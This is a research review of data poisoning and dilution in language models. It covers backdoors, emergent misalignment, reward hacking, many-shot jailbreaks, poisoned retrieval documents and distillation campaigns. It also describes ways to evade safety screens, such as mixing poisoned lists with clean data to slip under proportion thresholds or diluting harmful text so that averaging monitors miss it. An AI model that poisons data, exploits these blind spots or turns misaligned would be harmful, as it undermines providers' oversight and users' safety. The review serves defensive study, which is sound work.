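At the 75% dose, letting Qwen write 256 tokens of reasoning before each answer hid most of the effect, reducing the drop from 21 points to 5. Kaplan found malicious reasoning followed by a harmless answer in fewer than 2% of replies. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training more chance to influence the answer.

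A provider that tested this model only with reasoning on could therefore approve it even after training on 4,500 harmful examples. A customer who then switched reasoning off to save money would get the changed behaviour. Kaplan tested two small models and ran most doses only once, so the jump at 90% may not occur at the same point in other models.

### Detecting the change inside the model

Internal measurements can detect smaller amounts of harmful data than tests of a model's answers can. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the file (300 examples) was harmful, while the misalignment score was still zero.

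Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, turned this idea into a detector for fine-tuned models. It needs the original model, the fine-tuned model and 10 to 30 prompts, but no examples labelled as harmful. It works as follows:

1. Run each prompt through both models and record their internal activity at a middle layer.
2. Subtract the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Use a sparse autoencoder to split the difference into features, and remove those that mostly reflect writing style.
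4. Measure the size of what remains, average it over the prompts, and compare it with the score of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on medical advice that was 1% to 20% harmful. Even at 1%, the detector separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a contaminated case scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 5% harmful data, the AUROC was at least 0.95 for three of the four models tested, but only about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B, because its scores varied much more after clean fine-tuning. Low-rank fine-tuning also reduced the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86.

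The reported false positive rate is below 2.5% because Parekh set the alarm at two standard deviations above the average clean score. If clean scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% will exceed that level. A provider that checked 1,000 harmless models could then expect about 23 false alarms, and more if its customers' data differed from the clean data used to set the alarm. Parekh did test two other kinds of harmless training, on a legal persona and on random tokens, and neither raised the score.

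Kaplan's results are a reason for caution about both sensitivity and false alarms. Kaplan used a different internal measure, and its power-seeking score for Qwen3.5-9B had not changed when 7.5% of the training file (450 examples) was harmful. Training on correct medical advice alone changed that score about twice as much as adding harmful content then did. Parekh's method may be better at filtering out such harmless changes, but it would need testing on many ordinary fine-tuning jobs before a provider could rely on it.

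Parekh also reports that the model's output became visibly harmful only when the share of harmful data reached 7.5%. Parekh amplified the differences between the original and fine-tuned models, then counted harmful answers to 30 prompts. At 7.5%, four of the 30 answers were harmful. This is weak evidence for a threshold, because a model that gives harmful answers 9% of the time would still give none in 30 about one time in 17. The paper gives the amount of harmful data only as a share, so we can't convert 7.5% into a number of examples.

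### Harmful examples are not interchangeable

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that some harmful examples matter much more than others, a difference that counts and shares don't capture. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then used data attribution, which uses training gradients to estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour, and checked the estimates by retraining the model on different selections of examples.

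Training on only the most influential 5% of the examples (295) produced up to 60% misalignment, compared with about 20% for a different 5%. A random 5% produced about as much misalignment as the full file. Removing a random fifth of the file made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth cut misalignment by five percentage points, while removing the least influential fifth raised it by almost ten.

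A selection of 1% (59 examples) had little effect in a single pass, which at 16 examples per update would have been only four updates. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the number of updates in a full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment and the least influential 1% produced hardly any. This fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that the number of training steps on harmful data matters, but it also shows that repetition can't make up for weak examples.

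Moderation classifiers are not good at picking out the influential examples. In a file of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly. Yet removing the 20% of examples it rated most harmful reduced misalignment slightly less than removing the 20% that attribution ranked most influential, even though WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice. The influential examples also differ between models. Rankings from different models were moderately correlated for car advice, but some were negatively correlated for career and education advice. A provider therefore can't use one list of especially dangerous examples for every model.

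### Count or share?

The table gives the smallest amount of harmful data that had a clear effect in each study that reported one. It includes the ten-example result from Qi and colleagues for comparison.

| Study | Model and training | What changed | Harmful examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Lost refusals | 10 | 100% |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 open models | Lost refusals | 25 to 100 (averaged) | 0.5% to 2% |
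| Ham and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Lost refusals | 100 (lowest tested) | 10% |
| Paulo and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B, career advice | Emergent misalignment | 295 | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, health advice | Emergent misalignment | 1,500 | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, code | Emergent misalignment | 4,500 | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o, finance, health and legal advice | Emergent misalignment | 5,400 | 90% |
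| Kaplan | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | More self-interested answers | 3,000 | 50% |
| Kaplan | Llama 3.1 8B | More self-interested answers | 4,500 (lowest tested) | 75% |
| Kaplan | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | More self-interested answers | 5,400 | 90% |
| Parekh | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Harmful answers, with differences exaggerated | Not given | 7.5% |

The share of harmful examples in a training file seems to predict emergent misalignment better than their number does, at least when the clean examples are good answers to similar questions. The best evidence comes from comparing two studies. About 300 examples of bad advice made OLMo broadly misaligned when they made up the whole file, but GPT-4o's misalignment score stayed at zero when 300 of the 6,000 examples in its file (5%) were harmful. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models, topics and training methods also differed.

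The individual studies can't settle whether the number of harmful examples or their share of the file matters more. Wang, Ouyang, Bowen and Kaplan all kept the file size fixed, so a higher count always meant a higher share. Paulo and colleagues varied the count while keeping the share at 100%, and found that going from 295 random examples to 5,900 hardly changed the result. A larger count therefore adds little when the whole file is harmful, but the experiment didn't test what happens when harmful examples are mixed with clean ones. Ham and colleagues varied both file size and share, but to compare defences, not to separate the effects of count and share. None of these experiments added increasing amounts of clean data to a fixed set of harmful examples, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors.

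The case that the share of harmful examples matters is weaker for lost refusals. The benign examples were maths problems and book passages, which don't teach a model to refuse anything, so there is less reason to expect them to cancel the harmful ones. The doses of harmful data were also much smaller. A provider that limited harmful examples to 2% of a file would have accepted every file in the experiments by Bowen and colleagues. The same limit would have rejected all the files in the table that produced emergent misalignment, but only if the provider's classifier could recognise subtly wrong medical advice as harmful.

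## Does adding clean data weaken the effect?

The effect of adding clean data depends on what the data contains and when the model trains on it. Mixing ordinary clean data with harmful examples can make a model behave well in general conversation but badly in contexts that resemble the harmful examples. Training on clean data afterwards weakens many backdoors, and works best when the data teaches the opposite of the planted behaviour. Clean examples that look like the poisoned ones but lack the trigger can make a backdoor stronger.

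### Clean data mixed in

Mixing in clean data can remove the visible signs of emergent misalignment. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they added 30,000 ordinary instructions with good answers, the rate fell to between 3.4% and 6.4%. The original model's rate was 4.8%, so the clean data removed the measured effect even though the number of harmful examples was the same. They did only two runs of each kind, but the experiment tests dilution directly and supports the view that the proportion of harmful examples matters for general misbehaviour.

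However, a normal score on general questions doesn't prove that the harm is gone. *Conditional misalignment* mixed insecure code with helpful chat answers in different proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture. The researchers then asked eight general questions, both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer inside a code template. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

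| Insecure code in the file | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4 | 22.3 | Under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | Under 0.4 | 25.0 | Under 2.1 | 43.3 |

Both models looked safe on the plain questions even when 90% of the file was insecure code. With the template, cutting that share from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment remained at 5%. The answers with the template went beyond bad code to the same broad misbehaviour that undiluted insecure code produces, such as harmful advice and extreme opinions.

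The same thing happened when the clean data was very similar to the harmful data. In the recipe files, only the fish and seafood dishes contained poison. GPT-4o, trained on a file with 20% poisonous recipes, gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to a question about making money in the maritime industry. It gave none when the prompts didn't mention the sea. The results for GPT-4.1 were less clear. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to general questions from either model, but the appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving some even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

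The researchers suggest that harmful examples both shift a model's behaviour everywhere and teach it to behave differently in contexts like those in the examples. Clean chat data corrects the general shift but does little to correct the context-specific behaviour because, as with a backdoor, that behaviour rarely appears in ordinary chats.

This also weakens some of the evidence that a low share of harmful data is safe. Most experiments that found little emergent misalignment at low shares used general questions, so they could have missed misbehaviour of this kind. The researchers here knew which contexts to test because they had chosen the harmful data themselves, but a provider that has overlooked a few hundred poisonous recipes in its data has no reason to test its model with questions about fishing.

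### Clean data trained on afterwards

Clean training after the poisoning weakens backdoors, and the speed depends on what the clean data teaches. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia models with a backdoor that switched their output to German, then continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly. Three of the models had all reached nearly 100% attack success, but the backdoor faded from them at different rates, depending on how the researchers had spread the poison through the training batches. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about which way of spreading the poison makes a backdoor last longest.

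In one run, clean training even made the backdoor harder to notice. Just after poisoning, the model switched to German for the trigger and sometimes for phrases that resembled it. Further clean training soon stopped the model from switching on similar phrases, but its response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken the effect more. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought attack success close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Far fewer clean examples were needed when they targeted the planted behaviour. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers reduced the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The models and backdoors differ, so this isn't a strict comparison, but it suggests that one relevant clean example can do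 as much as hundreds of unrelated ones.

Preference training, a common later stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, can also suppress a backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted one that made models comply with harmful requests. They needed only 90 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning file of 24,500 to reach over 90% attack success. They then gave four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters clean preference training, using two methods:

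- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model directly on the pairs.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the main model to earn high scores.

Both methods brought attack success close to zero in every model.

The paper concludes that clean preference training switches a backdoor off without removing it, since poisoned preference data could bring it back. With PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had little effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models.

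That evidence is weaker than it sounds because the preference data in those runs was never clean. The runs show that poisoned preference training can preserve a backdoor, but not that it can revive one after clean training. A three-stage experiment on Llama came closer to testing that claim. The researchers fine-tuned the model on poisoned data, then used clean data for DPO and poisoned data for PPO. The backdoor mostly failed to return, so the clean stage may have removed most of it. Still, as the paper warns, testing each training stage separately can understate the risk of poison in several stages.

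Hu and colleagues found almost the opposite in their command-line agents. The table shows how often the attacker's command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, for two kinds of trigger, as the 4-billion-parameter model went through the three clean stages. In this model, 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned.

| After clean training by | Trigger that occurs in ordinary text | Trigger made of rare characters |
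|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Attack success was low right after pretraining, when the model didn't yet know the chat format. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning taught the model that format. Testing the pretrained model would therefore have understated the danger, and the later clean stages did little to reduce it.

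DPO suppressed Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor but not Hu and colleagues', probably mainly because the two backdoors triggered different behavior. Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection, which trains models to avoid harmful answers. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, so this data opposed it directly. Hu and colleagues' backdoor responded to ordinary requests about files and servers, which the data barely covered. The experiments also differ in other ways, as Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents and a much easier standard for success.

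Clean training after the harmful data also reduced emergent misalignment more than mixing the two did. *Conditional misalignment* reports that when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat answers, its rate of misaligned answers fell to almost zero on plain questions and to 0.41% with the code template. The rate with the template was still about ten times the plain rate, but far below the 22.3% from a mixture that was only 20% insecure code. A provider that can add its own clean stage after a customer's training therefore has some protection, but it would need to test the model in the contexts that the customer's data covers.

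### Clean data that resembles the poisoned data

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect alone but planted a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples. They named this homeopathic learning, after homeopathy's claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment used lists of numbers. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue number sequences in requests that all mentioned the same first name, which served as the trigger. The replies contained only whole numbers, but they could still pass on the habit of answering in German through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output on an unrelated subject. The clean examples were number lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for requests with other names or no name.

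A new copy of Qwen trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned the trigger name, and never otherwise.

Adding data also makes training longer, so the team checked whether the extra steps could explain the result. They trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as they had used for the large mixture, and the model still produced no German. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers.

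They also kept the file at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was 0% with no poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and returned to 0% when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the German rate peaked at about 35% poisoned and was only 36.7% at 30% poisoned. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the peak's exact height or position.

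The effect is not confined to subliminal learning. The table shows how often the planted trait appeared with the trigger in four experiments.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% (5,000 poisoned) | 72.0% (5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean) |
| Writing like a 19th-century person | 8.1% (600 poisoned) | 71.9% (600 poisoned, 20,000 clean) |
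| Misreading a digit as a 7 | 9.8% (500 poisoned) | 60.5% (500 poisoned, 9,000 clean) |
| Misaligned answers after reward hacking | 6.7% (970 poisoned) | 15.7% (194 poisoned, 776 clean) |

In the second experiment, the poisoned examples used outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean ones used names from the same book that are still current. The rates are probably too high because the AI judge was lenient. The researchers checked 220 answers from a different model in the same experiment, all of which the judge had counted as 19th-century, and agreed with only 55.5% of those judgments. But even half of 71.9% would be far above 8.1%.

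The third experiment used a small image classifier instead of a language model. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, mislabelled as 7. The researchers tested whether the patch also made the classifier misread the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had not poisoned. Adding correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this error rate sixfold. Adding the same number of other digits lowered it slightly, so the extra data alone can't explain the rise.

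The reward-hacking experiment is the most relevant to safety. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to pass the test without doing the task properly. In the poisoned examples, the model did this under an instruction to do so. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, so that a model connects the bad behaviour with the instruction rather than with its own general character. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction.

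Every training file had 970 examples, and every run took the same number of steps. Under the inoculation prompt, the model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, close to the original model's 4.3%. When the researchers replaced four-fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but was only 4.5% under the normal instruction. The rise to 15.7% is much smaller than the rises in the other experiments, but here both the number and the share of poisoned examples fell by 80%.

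### A regression model of the effect

The likely explanation is that clean examples help the model learn which feature predicts the trait. In the poisoned lists, the trigger name and the number task always appear together, so either could predict the trait. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the trait, which is evidence that the name is the predictor.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that explains an outcome by giving a weight to each feature and penalises large weights. The outcome here is the trait, and the two features are the task and the trigger. Their formula for the fraction of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is:

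L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and m is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty discourages attributing the harmful behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task fills the whole prompt and the trigger is only a name. For illustration, they set a = 50 and c = 1,500.

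With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, c/p is 1,500/5,000 = 0.3 and the last term is 1,500/50 = 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 3%. Almost all of the trait is tied to the number-list task, so it doesn't appear in answers to ordinary questions, which don't involve number lists.

Each fully similar clean list adds one to the resistance to blaming the task. Adding 1,000 of them raises that resistance from 50 to 1,050 and lowers the last term from 30 to about 1.4. The table shows how the blame shifts as the number of clean lists grows.

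| Clean lists | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because the penalty stops the model from learning the whole trait. The formula assumes only that a higher L means more German. L doesn't predict how often the model will speak German, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is a coincidence.

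Measurements of internal activity in two of the trained models fit this account. In the model trained only on poisoned lists, activity shifted slightly towards German on all prompts, with or without the name. In the model trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large when the name was present, and there was hardly any shift when it was absent.

### Where the strengthening stops

The formula predicts three limits, and the experiments broadly confirm them.

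First, the poisoned examples need a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the lists, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

Second, there must be enough poisoned examples. With unlimited clean data, L can't rise above 1/(1 + c/p), which is 77% for 5,000 poisoned lists and 25% for 500. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen averaged 72% German with 5,000 poisoned lists, 18% with 500 and none with 400, so the real cut-off is sharper than in the formula.

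Third, the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions, which have a q close to 0, replaced all the clean lists, the model produced no German. When they replaced half, the rate of German fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Unrelated data therefore weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it while some similar clean data remained. In the reward-hacking experiment, adding one set of general instructions still gave 9.7% misaligned answers, while adding maths problems gave 6.0%, no more than the poison alone.

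Too much clean data can also undo the effect when there are few poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, German rates reached 10% and 24% in two runs. With 200,000 clean lists, the rates were 0% and 2%, and most training batches contained no poisoned list. But with 1,500 poisoned lists and 400,000 clean ones, the rate still peaked at 42% or more in each run, even though poisoned lists made up less than 0.4% of the file. The formula leaves out batches, so it can't explain this.

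It also doesn't explain why some models need no clean data. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, learned to speak German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it did so every time the trigger appeared. The training method also matters. With a simpler optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), Gemma never learned the backdoor. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights, it learned the backdoor but lost it in six of nine runs.

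The experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, with data the researchers built for them. Nobody has tested the effect in pretraining or in a very large model. The effect also doesn't occur with every kind of harmful data. The risky financial advice already made Qwen misaligned without any clean examples, so there was no hidden effect for clean examples to reveal.

### Why a harmless subset may not stay harmless

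A provider can't assume that data is safe just because a model trained on it alone behaves well. The 5,000 poisoned lists would pass that test, and they would also pass a content classifier because they contain only numbers. If a developer bought them from one supplier and clean lists from another, and tested each purchase separately, it would approve both, and a model trained on the combined data would have the backdoor.

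A proportion threshold could make this worse. Suppose a provider could recognise the poisoned lists and rejected files that were more than 5% poisoned. It would reject the 5,000 lists alone, which had no visible effect. It would accept them mixed with 100,000 clean ones, because the poisoned share falls to 4.8%, even though that mixture produced German 72% of the time.

It is safer to test the model trained on the full mixture, after every later stage of training. Even that test can miss a backdoor if the prompts don't contain the trigger. Prompts that nearly match the trigger may help a little. In the reward-hacking experiment, the trained model still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time when an instruction only resembled the inoculation prompt, compared with 5% for the original model.

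Developers may also be able to change the clean data so that it no longer singles out the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates or tags that reveal which source an example came from, but they haven't tested this. Developers could also put the suspected trigger in some clean examples, so that the model sees it without the bad behaviour. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that safe examples with an inoculation prompt can weaken the link between that prompt and the unwanted trait. Adding the trigger to clean examples only works if developers already suspect what it is, which they do when they wrote the inoculation prompt themselves but usually don't when poisoned data comes from outside.

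## How does dilution work in prompts and streams of requests?

The same arithmetic applies to screens for deployed models as to screens for training files, but a single harmful item can be enough to cause harm once a model is deployed. For example, answering one request for attack code can do this, no matter what else is in the prompt.

### Averages and maximums in a long prompt

Suppose a screen splits a long prompt into 100 windows of equal length and scores each one for harm from 0 to 1. One window scores 0.95 and the other 99 score 0.02. The average is 0.029, barely above the 0.02 average of a harmless prompt, so a cut-off that accepts ordinary prompts will probably accept this one too. The maximum is 0.95, however much benign text surrounds the harmful window.

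Using the maximum window score causes more false alarms, as does rejecting a file for a single flagged line. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of benign windows and its errors are independent, a benign prompt of 100 windows has a 9.5% chance of raising a false alarm (1 − 0.999^100). To keep the rate for the whole prompt at 0.1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one benign window in 100,000.

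Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured both kinds of error at Google DeepMind. They used activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt and so add very little computation. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and then tested the probes on requests surrounded by whole repositories of code. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

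| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with a learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest single-token scores, larger probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
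| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The simplest probe averaged its scores across the whole prompt, which made it useless on long prompts. Taking the maximum score instead fixed that, but one version flagged four out of five harmless prompts. The team had set the cut-offs using short prompts, which give a classifier far fewer chances to make a mistake.

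The ten-token probe did well on both counts, and its false alarm rate is more impressive than it looks. A prompt of 900,000 tokens holds 90,000 separate ten-token windows, so if errors were independent, the probe would wrongly flag about one window in seven million. A provider can't check a rate that low on a few thousand short prompts, so it needs benign test prompts as long as the ones it expects to receive.

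Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. A cheaper improvement is to send only the uncertain cases to a language model. When the team passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

Short windows can still miss harm that builds gradually. The ten-token probe missed 26% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns.

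Benign text makes guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, less likely to catch harmful text, even though they read the whole prompt and don't explicitly average anything. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful texts among Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guard models, counting strict and lenient settings separately. On average, the models caught 76% of the harmful texts in inputs of about 250 words and 25% in inputs of about 32,000 words.

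As a control, the input was filled with copies of the harmful text, which made it longer without diluting it. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution. The drop varied widely by model, from 84% to 69% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and from 86% to 0.1% for WildGuard. WildGuard's drop was partly a formatting failure, since about 40% of its outputs at the longest input length were unreadable.

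To remedy this, they split the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, judged each chunk separately, and flagged the whole input if any chunk was flagged. For 32,000-word inputs, this raised the average F1 score of six guard models from 40 to 79. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that were correct, and 100 is perfect. Chunking uses more computing power, and it hardly helped the models that already performed well on long text.

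### Harmful examples in the prompt

A prompt can also contain examples for the model to imitate. This is called in-context learning, and it changes the model's answers without changing its weights.

A model usually becomes more likely to comply with a harmful request as more harmful examples precede it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) varied the number of examples from 32 to 256. Compliance rose from 22% to 39.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, but in Llama-3.1-8B it peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. With 256 examples, it was 10.7% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% in DeepSeek-V3. Adding one fixed example of safe behaviour just before the model answered kept the compliance rate stable at every count, even when harmful examples outnumbered it 256 to one. A benign example's content and position can therefore matter far more than how much it lowers the proportion of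 harmful examples.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found that compliance rose with both the number and the share of harmful examples. It interprets the benign examples as evidence against the behavior that the harmful ones demonstrate.

It is less clear whether such examples make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Kaplan prefaced each question to Qwen3.5-9B with 100 harmful medical exchanges, written as if the model had given the answers itself. The model's rate of acceptable answers about gaining resources or power stayed within 2.5 percentage points of its rate after 100 correct exchanges. It also gave no harmful answers to the 194 medical questions it answered.

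The examples did make Qwen leave 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens, which never happened with correct examples. A provider that counted only harmful answers would have missed this. Kaplan ran the test only with reasoning on, the setting that hid most of the change after fine-tuning, so the result may not hold with reasoning off.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect from eight harmful answers, but only in some models. Presenting the same bad financial or sports advice as example answers instead of documents raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misaligned answers to general questions by 30 to 32 percentage points, from below 1%. The difference was smaller for Grok 4.1, and there was none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The Qwen3.5 result agrees with Kaplan's result for Qwen.

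In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, where the model refused more often. A limit on the number of examples would therefore be hard to choose. A clearer defence is a system message that marks the text as untrusted evidence. In four tests where Gemini had given misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time, adding this message reduced misaligned answers to zero out of 105 in each test. The researchers did not test the message against attacks optimised to defeat it.

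### Planted documents in retrieval

Many AI products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt before the model answers. The share of harmful documents in the store is a poor guide to risk because only the best matches reach the model.

*TRIS* (2026) reports that in an early attack called PoisonedRAG, five planted documents per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. Five documents would be 0.0005% of a store of a million, but retrieval can undo that dilution. If the system retrieves five passages and all of them are planted, they make up 100% of the retrieved text in the prompt.

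The more recent *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker further, to one planted document for each target question. For the attack to work, the search must return that document and the model must then adopt its claim. The paper's retrieval measure counts a hit on any planted document, including one written for another question, so it can overstate how often the search returns the intended one.

A large share of harmful documents doesn't always produce many unsafe answers, though. Liu and colleagues built a document store with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and retrieved eight for each question. Harmful documents made up 26% of those retrieved about finance and 46% about sports. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, only 1.0% of answers to relevant questions were unsafe for finance and 2.6% for sports. When it presented them as behaviour to continue, the figures were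 18.8% and 54.5%.

The low figures probably don't contradict PoisonedRAG. Its documents were written to rank highly in a particular search and supply a particular false answer, while the documents behind the low figures contained reckless advice that a model could recognise and compare with safe advice. A false fact may also look harmless to a content classifier, so the defences in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) include checks on where documents came from and limits on how much retrieved text can influence the answer. A provider can also screen each document as it enters the store and screen the few documents retrieved again before the model reads them, and a large store doesn't weaken either check.

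### Accounts and mixed traffic

Twenty flagged requests are 2% of the total for an account that sends 1,000 requests, but 0.2% for one that sends 10,000. A rule that blocks accounts when more than 1% of their requests are flagged would block the first account and miss the second, although both may have received the same 20 harmful answers.

OpenAI's published rules seem to limit repeated risky requests rather than the proportion of requests that are risky. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary loss of access when suspicious activity exceeds "defined thresholds", but OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, so some could be proportions.

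The rules also depend on whose requests OpenAI counts together. If an organisation's app has thousands of users, one abusive user could go unnoticed in the total traffic. OpenAI recommends that developers attach a stable identifier to each user's requests so that it can judge and block that user separately. Under the cyber rules, an organisation that doesn't send identifiers risks losing access for all its users.

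Counting requests per account doesn't help when one actor controls many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three campaigns of this kind to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, they used distillation to copy the abilities of its model Claude, in breach of its terms. Together, the campaigns had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

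A single distillation prompt can look like ordinary work, so a classifier that judges each request separately may not flag it. Anthropic looked for repetition across accounts and linked the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods.

If those links are missing, a provider can still compare the mix of requests with normal traffic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) did this with batches of 1,500 requests. They converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measured how far each batch differed from past benign requests, and set the alarm threshold using only benign batches. The detector flagged 59.0% of batches when attackers had sent 5% of the requests, 93.7% at 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. It flagged only 0.3% of benign batches.

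Real traffic is harder to screen. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applied the same kind of test to weekly logs of real chats. The test was set to a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. It caught 60% of weeks containing a simulated campaign of maths questions, while monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1%.

Khilar's best detector looked for groups of accounts whose topics departed from normal in the same direction. It ignored the size of the departure, because adding ordinary requests shrinks each account's departure without changing its direction. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the detector caught every undiluted maths campaign. When half the requests were ordinary, it caught 50% to 96%, depending on the setup, while Khilar's two other detectors of this general type caught none. False alarms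 were at most about 2%.

This success doesn't carry over to a large provider. The simulated attackers held 14% to 50% of the accounts under observation, whereas 50 attackers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. Khilar found no usable detector at 2.5% or below. The best detector also raised an alarm every week when ten harmless accounts ran a standard maths test, so a person would need to review its alarms before anyone lost access.

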